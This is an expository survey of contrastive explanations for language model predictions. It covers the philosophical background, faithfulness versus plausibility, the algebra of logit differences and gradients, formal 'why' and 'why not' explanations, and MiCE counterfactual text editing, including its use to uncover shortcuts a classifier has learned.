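# Contrastive explanations of language model predictions: faithfulness and human understanding

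## Contrastive explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

A contrastive explanation of a language model's output gives the reason the model produced that output rather than a specific alternative. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict words or sort texts into categories. It computes its outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can read the reason for an output directly off those numbers, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations. How good an explanation is depends on whether it matches what the model computes and whether people can understand and use it.

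*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a short biography and the occupation label "dentist". In the biography, Dr. Ismaili has 25 years of experience, works with the Medical Center of Arlington, specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery (surgery of the mouth, jaws and face) and speaks English. Almost any of these details could help explain why the label is "dentist", perhaps even the years of experience. If the question is why the label is "dentist" and not "accountant", experience and speaking English no longer help, because accountants share them, but any of the medical words can answer it. If the question is why the label is "dentist" and not "surgeon", the medical centre doesn't help either, because surgeons also work in such places, and the word "Surgery" favours "surgeon" if it favours either label,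 which leaves hardly anything except the word "Oral".

The fact is the output being explained, here "dentist". The foil is the alternative the questioner contrasts it with, which is "accountant" in one question and "surgeon" in the other. The fact is the same in both questions, but which words in the biography are useful depends on the foil. A person would reason from the biography this way, though a model might have arrived at "dentist" in a different way.

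### The difference condition

The terms "fact" and "foil" come from philosophy. Peter Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, defended the view that explaining an event means giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and people accept only a few as explanations. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. The cause that counts as the explanation can also depend on who is asking. A farmer in India may blame a famine on the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames it on the government's failure to store food. Both can be right, because the farmer is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries.

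Lipton (1990) turned this observation into a rule, the difference condition. To explain why P (the fact) rather than Q (the foil), "we must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q", where not-Q is the foil's failure to happen. That difference consists of "a cause of P" and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ..." (quoted in Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012, *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*).

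In one of Lipton's examples, Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had untreated syphilis, it does not explain the contrast, although it still caused Smith's paresis.

In that example both men could have fallen ill, but a classifier that picks one label rejects the others. The condition can also handle exclusive alternatives like these. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, and an invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford did not also invite him. Lewis's own theory gives a worse answer. It requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Monash's invitation meets this requirement even if Oxford also invited Lewis, but in that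 case the invitation does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

Lipton's condition is hard to apply to a thermometer. The mercury rose rather than fell because the temperature rose. This is a good explanation, but there is no second thermometer whose mercury fell and whose history we could check for the missing rise in temperature. Lipton admits that the condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, and he leaves open what to do when several differences exist at once and some counteract others. Lavelle and colleagues argue that the condition also needs a significant adjustment before it can admit absences as causes, as when a wound turns septic because nobody treated it. Lipton concedes in the 2004 edition of *Inference to the Best Explanation* that some explanations fall outside the condition, as Lyons notes in *Review of Inference to the Best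 Explanation* (2006).

All these difficulties carry over to language models. The model takes one biography and outputs one label, so there is no second case. Dozens of words may each shift the prediction slightly towards the fact or the foil. A model may also predict a label because a word is missing, which methods that only highlight words in the text cannot show.

The missing second case is less of a problem, though, for people who study models than for people who study patients. Lipton suggests that the ideal experiment would compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without paresis, but nobody can observe that second Smith. A researcher with a language model can change the biography, or the numbers inside the model, and run it again. The researcher still has to choose among the many ways in which the outcome might have been different. Lipton gives the example of a race won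 by a runner called Johnson. There are too many possibilities to say anything useful about what would have happened if Johnson had lost, but the question becomes manageable if it specifies that he lost to Christie. Naming a foil narrows the choice in the same way, though it still leaves more than one possible answer.

### Whether people explain this way

The computer scientist Tim Miller did the most to bring this philosophy into research on AI. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences. The first finding he lists is that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, rather than simply why it happened. The support comes partly from philosophical arguments based on examples and partly from psychological research suggesting that people ask about what surprises them. If so, the questioner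 expected something else, which is the foil.

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people learned to sort items into categories. Their explanations of why an item belonged to a category implicitly referred to an alternative category, and the choice of alternative affected how well participants learned.

Most why-questions leave the foil unspoken, which makes misunderstanding easy. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners guess the intended foil. Two hundred people, in four groups, read the same 15 short scenes, including one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose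 what a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next). However, every answer offered to the first group was a contrast, so the experiment shows how people pick a foil but gives little evidence on whether they always have one.

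Why-questions probably do not all have a foil. Miller's own review mentions philosophers who think that questions asked out of plain curiosity have none, and other experiments have found that people do not always explain contrastively. The weaker claim that a contrast often determines what a questioner wants to know is enough to justify building contrasts into explanations of models. It is also a reason to state the foil openly, since a model may well assume a different foil from the one a user has in mind when asking only "why?" When Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same 15 scenes they had given people, the models' most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 scenes for the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, and only 5 for the worst.

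Philosophers also disagree about whether a contrastive explanation is a complete explanation. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, discusses Lipton's example of an evening at the theatre. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Gijsbers adds the case of somebody who keeps sticking a knife into their own hand and says that fire would hurt more. This may explain why they use a knife rather than fire, but nobody would accept it as the reason they stab themselves. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a fuller explanation that nobody can ever give in full. I find this the most useful way to think about contrastive explanations of models too.

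 A correct answer to "why dentist rather than accountant?" may leave out nearly everything about how the model arrived at "dentist".

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model produced one output rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes what change would have produced the other output. Writers often confuse the two, partly because both involve something that did not happen. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is an imagined alternative to the outcome, from the counterfactual, which is an imagined alternative to the cause.

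"Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The counterfactual, Elizabeth not being hot, is the same in both cases.

With a language model, an edit to the text can serve both purposes. Suppose somebody changes "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery" in the biography to "Cardiac Surgery", and the label changes from "dentist" to "surgeon". The edit is a counterfactual explanation because it states a change that yields the other output. It also supplies the second case that the thermometer example lacked. The two biographies differ only in those few words, so the words must have caused the label to change from the fact, "dentist", to the foil, "surgeon".

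The edit works as a contrastive explanation only if it changes the label to the right foil, "surgeon". A change to "nurse" would answer a different question. The edit should also be small, since a reader could not tell which change mattered if the whole biography were rewritten. Even this small edit is ambiguous, because it both removes wording that favours "dentist" and adds wording that favours "surgeon", and the new label alone does not show which of the two changed the prediction. Deleting "Oral and Maxillofacial" without replacing it would help to find out.

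A contrastive explanation does not have to involve an edit. For example, a list of the words that favour "dentist" over "surgeon" is contrastive, but it does not show how to obtain the label "surgeon".

### From text to output

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, each layer working on the results of the one before. The hidden representation at a given layer is the vector that encodes the input at that layer.

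The last step is simple. Write **h** for the hidden representation just before the output. The final linear layer holds one row of weights, **w**ᵢ, for each possible output *i*. The model multiplies each number in **h** by the matching weight in the row and adds up the products:

zᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **h**

The result zᵢ is the logit of output *i*, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

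pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, which are occupations for the biographies and all the tokens in the vocabulary for a model that writes text. A model that writes text repeats the calculation for each new token.

The choice of foil matters even at this level. Suppose the logits are 4 for "dentist", 3 for "surgeon" and −1 for "accountant". Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The logit difference is the logit of the fact, "dentist", minus that of the foil, so it is 1 against "surgeon" and 5 against "accountant". Raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of this difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities, so "dentist" is about 2.7 times as probable as "surgeon" and 148 times as probable as "accountant".

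Suppose that mentioning a medical centre adds 1 to the logits of both medical occupations. The probability ratio of "dentist" to "accountant" rises from 148 to about 403, but the ratio of "dentist" to "surgeon" doesn't change. The probability of "dentist" rises only from 0.727 to 0.730, so looking at it alone would show almost nothing about how the mention affects either contrast.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

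An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work follows this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a rationale, the words that a person marked as the reason for a label.

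The contrastive method of Jacovi and colleagues produces an explanation that is faithful but opaque. It removes everything from the hidden representation that does not affect the final layer's choice between fact and foil. What remains captures that last step exactly, but it is a long list of numbers, and nobody could learn from looking at it why the model classified Dr. Ismaili as a dentist.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that gives plausible but false explanations by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Better decisions by users therefore do not establish that an explanation is faithful.

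Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the reasoning they would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot be used to test faithfulness either, because when a model misclassifies a biography, a faithful explanation has to give the model's actual reasons, even if they are bad. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when the decision is serious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is given such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who might have been safer with no explanation.

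How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on a few assumptions, which researchers seldom stated:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. An explanation should not change much when the input and the output barely do.
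- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the words that an explanation marks as important should then change the prediction.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Two programs can give the same answers by different methods, and words do not contribute independently to a prediction. For example, "oral" means something different before "surgery" than before "history". Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumptions as ones researchers make in practice, and do not claim that they are true.

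Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so a long enough search will find an input where the two do not match. Nearly every method will fail a strict test, so the result is not very informative. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method may be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes explanations as approximations and assesses them for faithfulness and plausibility. It adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps users do what they set out to do.

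Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output, so it depends on both the model and the person. In Jacovi and Goldberg's version, participants see the input and the explanation, but have no access to the model, and try to predict its decision. This is a stricter test than asking whether people like an explanation, because their predictions can be wrong. However, an explanation can help people predict correctly even if it is unfaithful. One that mentions teeth would help anyone guess "dentist", whether or not the model used the mention of teeth.

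Contrast seems to make explanations shorter without making them false. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a company that hires an applicant. The application was a cause of the hiring, but the applicant would have applied in either case, so an answer to "why hire this person rather than not?" can leave it out. This may be harder to do for a language model, because the difference between two logits can be the sum of hundreds of small contributions, many of them cancelling out. An explanation that names one word then omits causes that did distinguish the fact from the foil, so making an explanation easier to understand may also make it less accurate.

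## What can be proved about a contrast between two labels

The last layer of a classifier only multiplies and adds, so algebra can exactly separate what favours the fact over the foil from what favours both equally. Jacovi and colleagues base their contrastive method on this separation. The separation does not apply to the earlier layers, where a language model does most of its computation.

### The contrastive direction

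Let **w**₁ be the fact's row of weights in the last layer and **w**₂ the foil's row. The logit difference is then

z₁ − z₂ = **w**₁ · **h** − **w**₂ · **h** = (**w**₁ − **w**₂) · **h** = **u** · **h**

The vector **u** = **w**₁ − **w**₂ is the contrastive direction. Softmax gives the higher probability to the label with the higher logit, so the fact is more probable than the foil exactly when **u** · **h** is positive. If the classifier also adds a constant to each logit, as many do, the condition is that **u** · **h** plus the fact's constant minus the foil's is positive. The other labels' weights do not affect this comparison.

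Any hidden representation is the sum of a part that lies along **u** and a part **v** at right angles to it. Being at right angles means that **u** · **v** = 0, which is the same as **w**₁ · **v** = **w**₂ · **v**. The part **v** therefore adds the same amount to both logits. The projection of Jacovi and colleagues discards **v** and keeps the rest:

C(**h**) = [(**u** · **h**) / (**u** · **u**)] **u**

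The expression in square brackets is a single number. For a given fact and foil, **u** is the same for every biography, so the projections of all biographies lie on one line and differ only in their position on it. That position is the logit difference divided by a constant. The projection therefore contains no more information about a particular biography than the logit difference does. To find out which words produced the difference, a researcher has to change something and see how it affects the difference.

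### Measuring the effect of a change

Jacovi and colleagues measure the response to an intervention as the fact's share of the two probabilities, p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), before the intervention minus its share afterwards. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the intervention removed something that favoured the fact over the foil, and negative if it removed something that favoured the foil.

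The share has a simple form. The denominators of the two softmax probabilities cancel, and dividing top and bottom by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))) = σ(**u** · **h**)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The share depends on **h** only through **u** · **h**. The projection doesn't change that quantity, because **u** · C(**h**) = (**u** · **h**)(**u** · **u**) / (**u** · **u**) = **u** · **h**. So the projection doesn't change the share either.

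This also means the measure can be calculated without the projection. Masking a word (replacing it with a placeholder) gives the same share with or without projecting afterward.

Suppose, for example, that **h** has only three numbers, (2, 1, 3), and that the rows of weights are (1, 1, 1) for "dentist", (1, 0, 1) for "surgeon" and (0, 1, 0) for "accountant". The logits are 6, 5 and 1, so the model outputs "dentist". Suppose also that masking one word of the biography turns **h** into (2, −0.5, 3).

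| | Dentist rather than surgeon | Dentist rather than accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive direction **u** | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Logit difference before masking | 1 | 5 |
| Logit difference after masking | −0.5 | 5 |
| Share of "dentist" before masking | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Share of "dentist" after masking | 0.378 | 0.993 |
| Measure | 0.35 | 0 |

The word matters a great deal to the choice between "dentist" and "surgeon", and not at all to the choice between "dentist" and "accountant".

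The projection against "surgeon" is (0, 1, 0). Running the last layer on it gives logits of 1 for "dentist", 0 for "surgeon" and 1 for "accountant". The share of "dentist" against "surgeon" is still 0.731, but "accountant" now ties with "dentist", and the probability of "dentist" among all three labels falls from 0.727 to 0.422. Jacovi and colleagues write in a footnote that discarding the irrelevant directions does not influence the two logits. Strictly, the logits change from 6 and 5 to 1 and 0 and only their difference stays the same, so the projection is reliable only for comparing "dentist" with "surgeon".

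The measure has a weakness when used to compare foils, because the logistic function is steep near 0 and flat further out. If masking another word lowered both logit differences by 1.5, the share would fall by 0.35 against "surgeon" but only by 0.022 against "accountant", from 0.993 to 0.971. The word would look about 15 times as important in the first contrast. A ranking of foils by this measure therefore partly reflects how close each foil's logit already was to that of the predicted label. The change in the logit difference itself doesn't have this problem.

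### Why two labels leave nothing to contrast

Many explanation methods use gradients. The gradient of an output is a list of numbers that give how fast the output changes as each number in the input, or in **h**, changes. If a classifier has only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the fact's share is simply its probability. The chain rule of calculus then gives

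∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) ∇(z₁ − z₂)

The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is always positive, so the gradient of the fact's probability points in the same direction as the gradient of the logit difference, and the two rank the words of a review in the same order. This is true at every layer, because the input can affect the probability only through the logit difference. Asking "why positive rather than negative?" therefore gives the same direction as asking about the probability of "positive". The sizes of the two gradients can differ greatly, however, because the factor shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

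The result does not extend to the fact's logit alone. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the input to every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, but the gradient of each logit can become almost anything. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, make the same point about a linear model. In the example above, adding 10 to the second weight of every label would raise the second number's contribution to the "dentist" logit from 1 to 11 without changing **u** or any of the probabilities.

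In practice, when there are two labels, explaining the fact's logit alone may give nearly the same result as explaining the logit difference, as Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues found for sentiment classification in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023). This is likely because each step of the usual training method changes the two rows of weights by equal and opposite amounts. Rows that start out small therefore end up nearly opposite, which makes the fact's logit about half the logit difference.

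With three or more labels, the choice of foil starts to matter. Wang and Wang prove that the gradient of the fact's probability is a positive multiple of

∇z₁ − Σₛ αₛ ∇zₛ

The sum runs over all the other labels, and each weight αₛ is that label's share of the probability that the model did not give to the fact. Explaining a probability therefore means contrasting the fact with a mixture of foils, in which more likely foils count more. In the example, "surgeon" has a weight of 0.982 and "accountant" a weight of 0.018. Explaining the probability of "dentist" is therefore almost the same as explaining "dentist rather than surgeon", and it attributes that probability almost entirely to the second number in **h**. Someone who wants to know why the label is not "accountant" needs the first and third numbers instead, and has to name that foil to get them.

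Wang and Wang tested the difference on nine image classifiers by slightly changing the pixels along each kind of gradient. Following the gradient of a single logit raised that logit without a matching rise in probability or accuracy, while following the weighted contrast raised both probability and accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, obtained similar results, though they had to correct an equation and allow pixel changes three times as large as the original paper stated. In their replication, contrasting the correct label with only its strongest rival also raised probability and accuracy. Although these results are for images, the algebra behind them applies to any classifier that ends in softmax.

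### "Why" and "why not" explanations

Gradients describe the effect of very small changes. Replacing a word is not a small change, and a second group of proofs covers changes of any size. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, treat a classifier as a logical rule over features, which could be facts about a loan applicant or the presence of words in a text. They define two kinds of explanation for a single prediction:

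- A "why" explanation is a sufficient set. If the features in it keep their values, the label stays the same whatever happens to the other features.
- A "why not" explanation is a flipping set. Some change to the features in it, with everything else left alone, produces a different label.

Both kinds must be minimal, which means that no feature can be dropped from the set.

A classifier might label a biography "dentist" if it mentions teeth (A) and a clinic (B), or if it mentions a degree in dentistry (C). If a biography mentions all three, the sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. Deleting only the degree or only the teeth doesn't change the label, because the remaining mentions still include a sufficient set. The label changes if the degree is deleted along with either of the other two, so the flipping sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

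Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the flipping sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in the family. In the example, the sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. Any set that hits both must contain C and either A or B, so the flipping sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both flipping sets are {C} and {A, B}, which are the sufficient sets.

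They derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults, but a shorter proof exists. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that a set of features can flip the prediction exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. If a set shares no feature with some sufficient set, changing it leaves that sufficient set's values intact, so the label cannot change. If it shares a feature with every sufficient set, then no sufficient set lies wholly outside it, so some change to it will flip the label. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the other half.

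One "why not" answer therefore gives only part of the "why". The flipping set {A, C} contains part of each sufficient set, but it leaves out the clinic, without which the teeth would not have been enough. A reader who sees only {A, C} can't tell which rule the classifier follows, because the simpler rule "A or C" has the same flipping set. The full list of flipping sets would determine which sets are sufficient, but it can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every explanation for classifiers built from decision trees on six datasets. In a dataset on lending, a prediction had about two flipping sets on average, and in one on German credit applicants it had 67, along with 59 sufficient sets.

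A flipping set with one member is more informative than a larger one because its single feature belongs to every sufficient set, so the label always depends on it. This makes it more useful to someone who can ask for only one explanation.

Flipping sets also tend to be short because they leave out the conditions they depend on. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) considers the same rule, "(A and B) or C", in a case where only A is true, so the rule fails. Making B true flips the result only if A stays true, whereas making C true flips it whatever A and B are. A flipping set does not show this difference, so the paper adds a list of the features that must stay as they are to guarantee the new label. For small neural networks trained on 21 tables of data, the flipping sets had about 2 features on average, and the added lists, which an ordinary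 "why not" answer leaves out, had about 21.

The theorem concerns changes from the predicted label to any other label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues state that it does not hold for a particular foil, such as "surgeon". The short proof still works if a sufficient set only has to rule out "surgeon", but such a set may leave "nurse" possible, so it need not explain why the label is "dentist".

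These sets are also hard to compute. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that the problem is harder still for neural networks. The duality helps somewhat, because collecting flipping sets and finding the smallest set that overlaps them all is often quicker than searching for a sufficient set directly, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023). *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applied this approach to the words of a text, with extra search techniques because the basic method could take too long when large changes were allowed. For language models, the duality is mainly useful as a guide to what a "why not" answer can and cannot contain.

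### Leaving causes out without saying anything false

Jacovi and colleagues argue that a foil lets an explanation leave out causes that the fact and the foil share. This holds exactly at the last layer. With "surgeon" as the foil, the projection discards (2, 0, 3), which contributes 5 of the 6 points in the "dentist" logit and 5 points to the "surgeon" logit, so the difference is 1 with or without it. An explanation that mentions only the second number in **h** omits most of what produced the "dentist" logit, but at that layer it still fully explains why that logit is higher than the one for "surgeon".

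A contrastive explanation can still mislead a reader who forgets the foil. Masking the word in the example has no effect on the choice between "dentist" and "accountant", so an explanation of that contrast can truthfully omit the word. But the model outputs "surgeon" without it, and the reader would not know that the label depended on this word.

A more serious difficulty is that the algebra applies to the numbers in **h**, but people want to know about the words. By the last layer, a single number may reflect many words and how they combine. Suppose the second number is high only if "Oral" and "Surgery" both appear. The last layer's weights don't show how to divide the credit for that number between the two words.

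The medical centre in Dr. Ismaili's biography seemed irrelevant to "why dentist rather than surgeon?", but an earlier layer might use it to interpret "oral" as a medical term. The medical centre would then help to cause the difference between the two logits even if it favoured neither label directly. We cannot tell from the last layer whether this happened, because it depends on how the model computed **h**.

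The same limit applies to concept erasure, which removes information about a concept, such as gender, from **h**. If the output stays the same after a linear erasure, Jacovi and colleagues conclude only that the last layer did not use the concept. An earlier layer may still have used it.

Masking a word and running the whole model again avoids this problem, because the effect of the change passes through every layer. But testing one word at a time can miss causes when the remaining words are enough to produce the same label. In the biography that mentions teeth, a clinic and a degree, masking any one of the three leaves the label unchanged. Dropping every feature that makes no difference by itself would therefore remove all three and leave no explanation.

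In the hiring example, whether the explanation may omit the application depends on the foil. The company would not have hired the person if they had not applied, so the application is a flipping set with one member and belongs to every sufficient set. But it cannot explain why the company hired the person rather than rejecting them, because rejecting an applicant also requires an application. If the foil is instead that the company did not hire them, which includes the case where they never applied, the application does make a difference.

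*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines a contrastive explanation that omits less. Its answer to "why P but not Q?" consists of a condition that holds in the actual case, a different condition for the alternative case, and a context that the two cases share. Each condition, together with the context, must guarantee its outcome, and the whole answer must be as short as possible. In explaining why an animal is a cat rather than a dog, "cannot fly" is not part of the difference, but it may belong in the context because it separates both animals from crows. The application in the hiring example would also belong in the context if the foil is a rejected applicant.

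## Editing the text until the prediction changes

Masking a word can show that a label depends on it, but masking only removes information. An edit can also add words, so it can show what the text would have had to contain for the model to output the foil. Most editing methods pair the classifier under study with a second model, the editor, which rewrites parts of the text until the classifier's label changes.

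### How MiCE finds an edit

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (2020) introduced MiCE, a method that later work on editing often uses as a reference point. MiCE trains an editor and then uses it to search for an edit, while the classifier stays unchanged. In their experiments, Ross, Marasović and Peters used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that they trained further to output labels, as the classifier. The editor was T5, a model that learned to fill gaps in text.

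MiCE trains its editor on texts with the label written at the front and between 20% and 55% of the tokens hidden. By learning to restore the hidden tokens, the editor learns to fill gaps with words that suit the label. To choose which tokens to hide, MiCE computes the gradient of the label's logit, adds up the absolute values of each token's entries in it, and hides the tokens with the largest totals.

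During the search, MiCE puts the foil at the front instead of the label, so the editor fills the gaps with words that suit the foil. Hiding more tokens makes the foil easier to reach but the edit larger, so MiCE looks for the smallest share of tokens that works, between 0 and 55%. It starts in the middle of this range and takes four steps, trying a smaller share after a success and a larger one after a failure. At each step the editor writes 15 versions and MiCE runs the classifier on each. If none produces the foil, MiCE keeps the three versions that give the foil the highest probability and edits those again, for up to three rounds, stopping after the first round that succeeds.

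This takes a lot of computing because every round after the first involves 180 new versions (15 for each combination of three texts and four shares). Editing a film review took about 15 seconds on average.

MiCE uses the gradient of a single logit, which can be misleading, as the proofs about softmax showed. This does limited harm because the gradient only determines where the editor may change the text. A bad choice can lead to a larger edit or none at all, but MiCE can't falsely report that the prediction changed, because it runs the classifier on every edited version.

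One of the paper's examples is a reading-test question about how Ann and her children are travelling to Linda's home. The passage is a letter to Ann whose writer promises to meet her "at the train station". The classifier answers "by train", and the foil is "on foot". MiCE replaces the station with "your home on foot" and changes "town" to "house" in the next sentence, and the classifier then answers "on foot". The edit shows that the mention of the station matters to the choice between train and foot.

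The edited letter now says that the writer and her husband will walk to Ann's home, which doesn't tell us how Ann will travel. The classifier seems to have picked the answer whose words appear in the passage, regardless of who is walking.

### Flip rate, minimality and fluency

Ross and colleagues measured three properties of the edits:

- The flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE finds an edit that produces the foil.
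- Minimality is the smallest number of words that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the number of words in the original. Lower is better.
- Fluency compares how well another language model predicts the two texts. The model guesses each token from the rest of the text, and the average error on the edited text is divided by the average error on the original. A value of 1 means that the edited text is as predictable as the original.

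The tests of MiCE used IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), newsgroup posts (six topics) and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The foil was always the classifier's second most probable label. The table also gives the results when MiCE hid random tokens instead of those with large gradients, and when it skipped training the editor.

| | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: minimality | Newsgroups: flip rate | Newsgroups: minimality | RACE: flip rate | RACE: minimality |
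|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 0.173 | 99.2% | 0.261 | 91.5% | 0.331 |
| Random tokens hidden | 100% | 0.257 | 96.8% | 0.378 | 79.9% | 0.440 |
| Untrained editor | 99.5% | 0.360 | 94.1% | 0.418 | not tested | not tested |

The full method almost always reached the foil, changing between 17% and 33% of the words. On film reviews, the flip rate hardly depended on how good the editor was. Even when MiCE gave the editor no labels, in training or in the search, it flipped 99.4% of the reviews, but the edits were more than twice as large as the full method's (0.369). A search that tries hundreds of versions will usually find one that works, so the size of an edit is a better measure of its quality than the flip rate.

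Fluency was between 0.97 and 0.98 for the full method. A value below 1 means that the edited text is slightly more predictable than the original, but predictable text can still fail to make sense. In one newsgroup example, the classifier had labelled a post about a baseball stadium as recreation, and the foil was a category consisting of a forum on atheism. MiCE replaced team names with "Atheists", so that the Atheists play in New York and negotiate over a stadium, and the classifier then classified the post as being about atheism.

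Later results confirm that automatic scores are a poor guide to how a text reads. For *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) collected 1,500 ratings of edited sentences from US central bank statements. They also scored fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. People gave the worst ratings to the editor with the best perplexity and the best ratings to the editor with the worst perplexity. Across all the sentences, perplexity had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.06). The size of the edit had a weak but clear negative correlation with them (−0.21), so people tended to find a sentence more fluent when the editor had changed less.

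### Finding a classifier's shortcuts

The most useful edits often look wrong. One review of about 100 words praises the film's characters and "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with a rating of 7/10. MiCE changed only the rating, to 4/10, and the predicted label went from positive to negative.

Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on ratings, and checked this on the 902 edits, out of about 5,000, that changed at most 5% of a review. They counted how often MiCE removed or inserted each word relative to how common the word was. When the foil was "positive", MiCE removed "4/10" most disproportionately, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible". When the foil was "negative", the top three removals were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". This is good evidence that the classifier had learned a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often the classifier relies on it, because the smallest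 edits are where a shortcut would turn up.

They also trained a second classifier on reading questions and planted a shortcut in its training data. In 10% of the data, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the right answer. This classifier was as accurate as the original one (84%), so an accuracy test could not have revealed the difference. But 17.2% of the edits that MiCE made for it contained the phrase. One passage states that all of a man's children went to university. MiCE inserted the phrase followed by a remark about three of them, and the classifier changed its answer from "all" to "three". A method that highlights words could not have found this, because the phrase was not in the original passage. The 17.2% may be somewhat too high as a measure of what the classifier had learned, because MiCE's editor normally trains on the classifier's training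 data and may have learned the phrase from there.

An edit can also help a developer investigate a single mistake. In another passage, Mark has flown once in George's small plane and thanks him for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The classifier predicts that Mark went up twice. With the correct answer, "only once", as the foil, MiCE rewrote the joke so that it no longer mentioned two trips, and the classifier then answered correctly. Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might next investigate whether the classifier fails on non-literal language. But the classifier may just be matching "two" with "twice", which would produce the same results. The edit identifies the joke as the text to investigate but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

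### Editors that do not consult the classifier

MiCE uses the classifier at every step, whereas *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) is a general-purpose editor. Wu and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on several collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence is a variation of the other. The user can choose what kind of change Polyjuice makes and where. Polyjuice then generates varied, realistic alternatives, which Wu and colleagues used to test, train and explain classifiers. Collecting training data this way took about 70% less human labelling work than writing the variations by hand.

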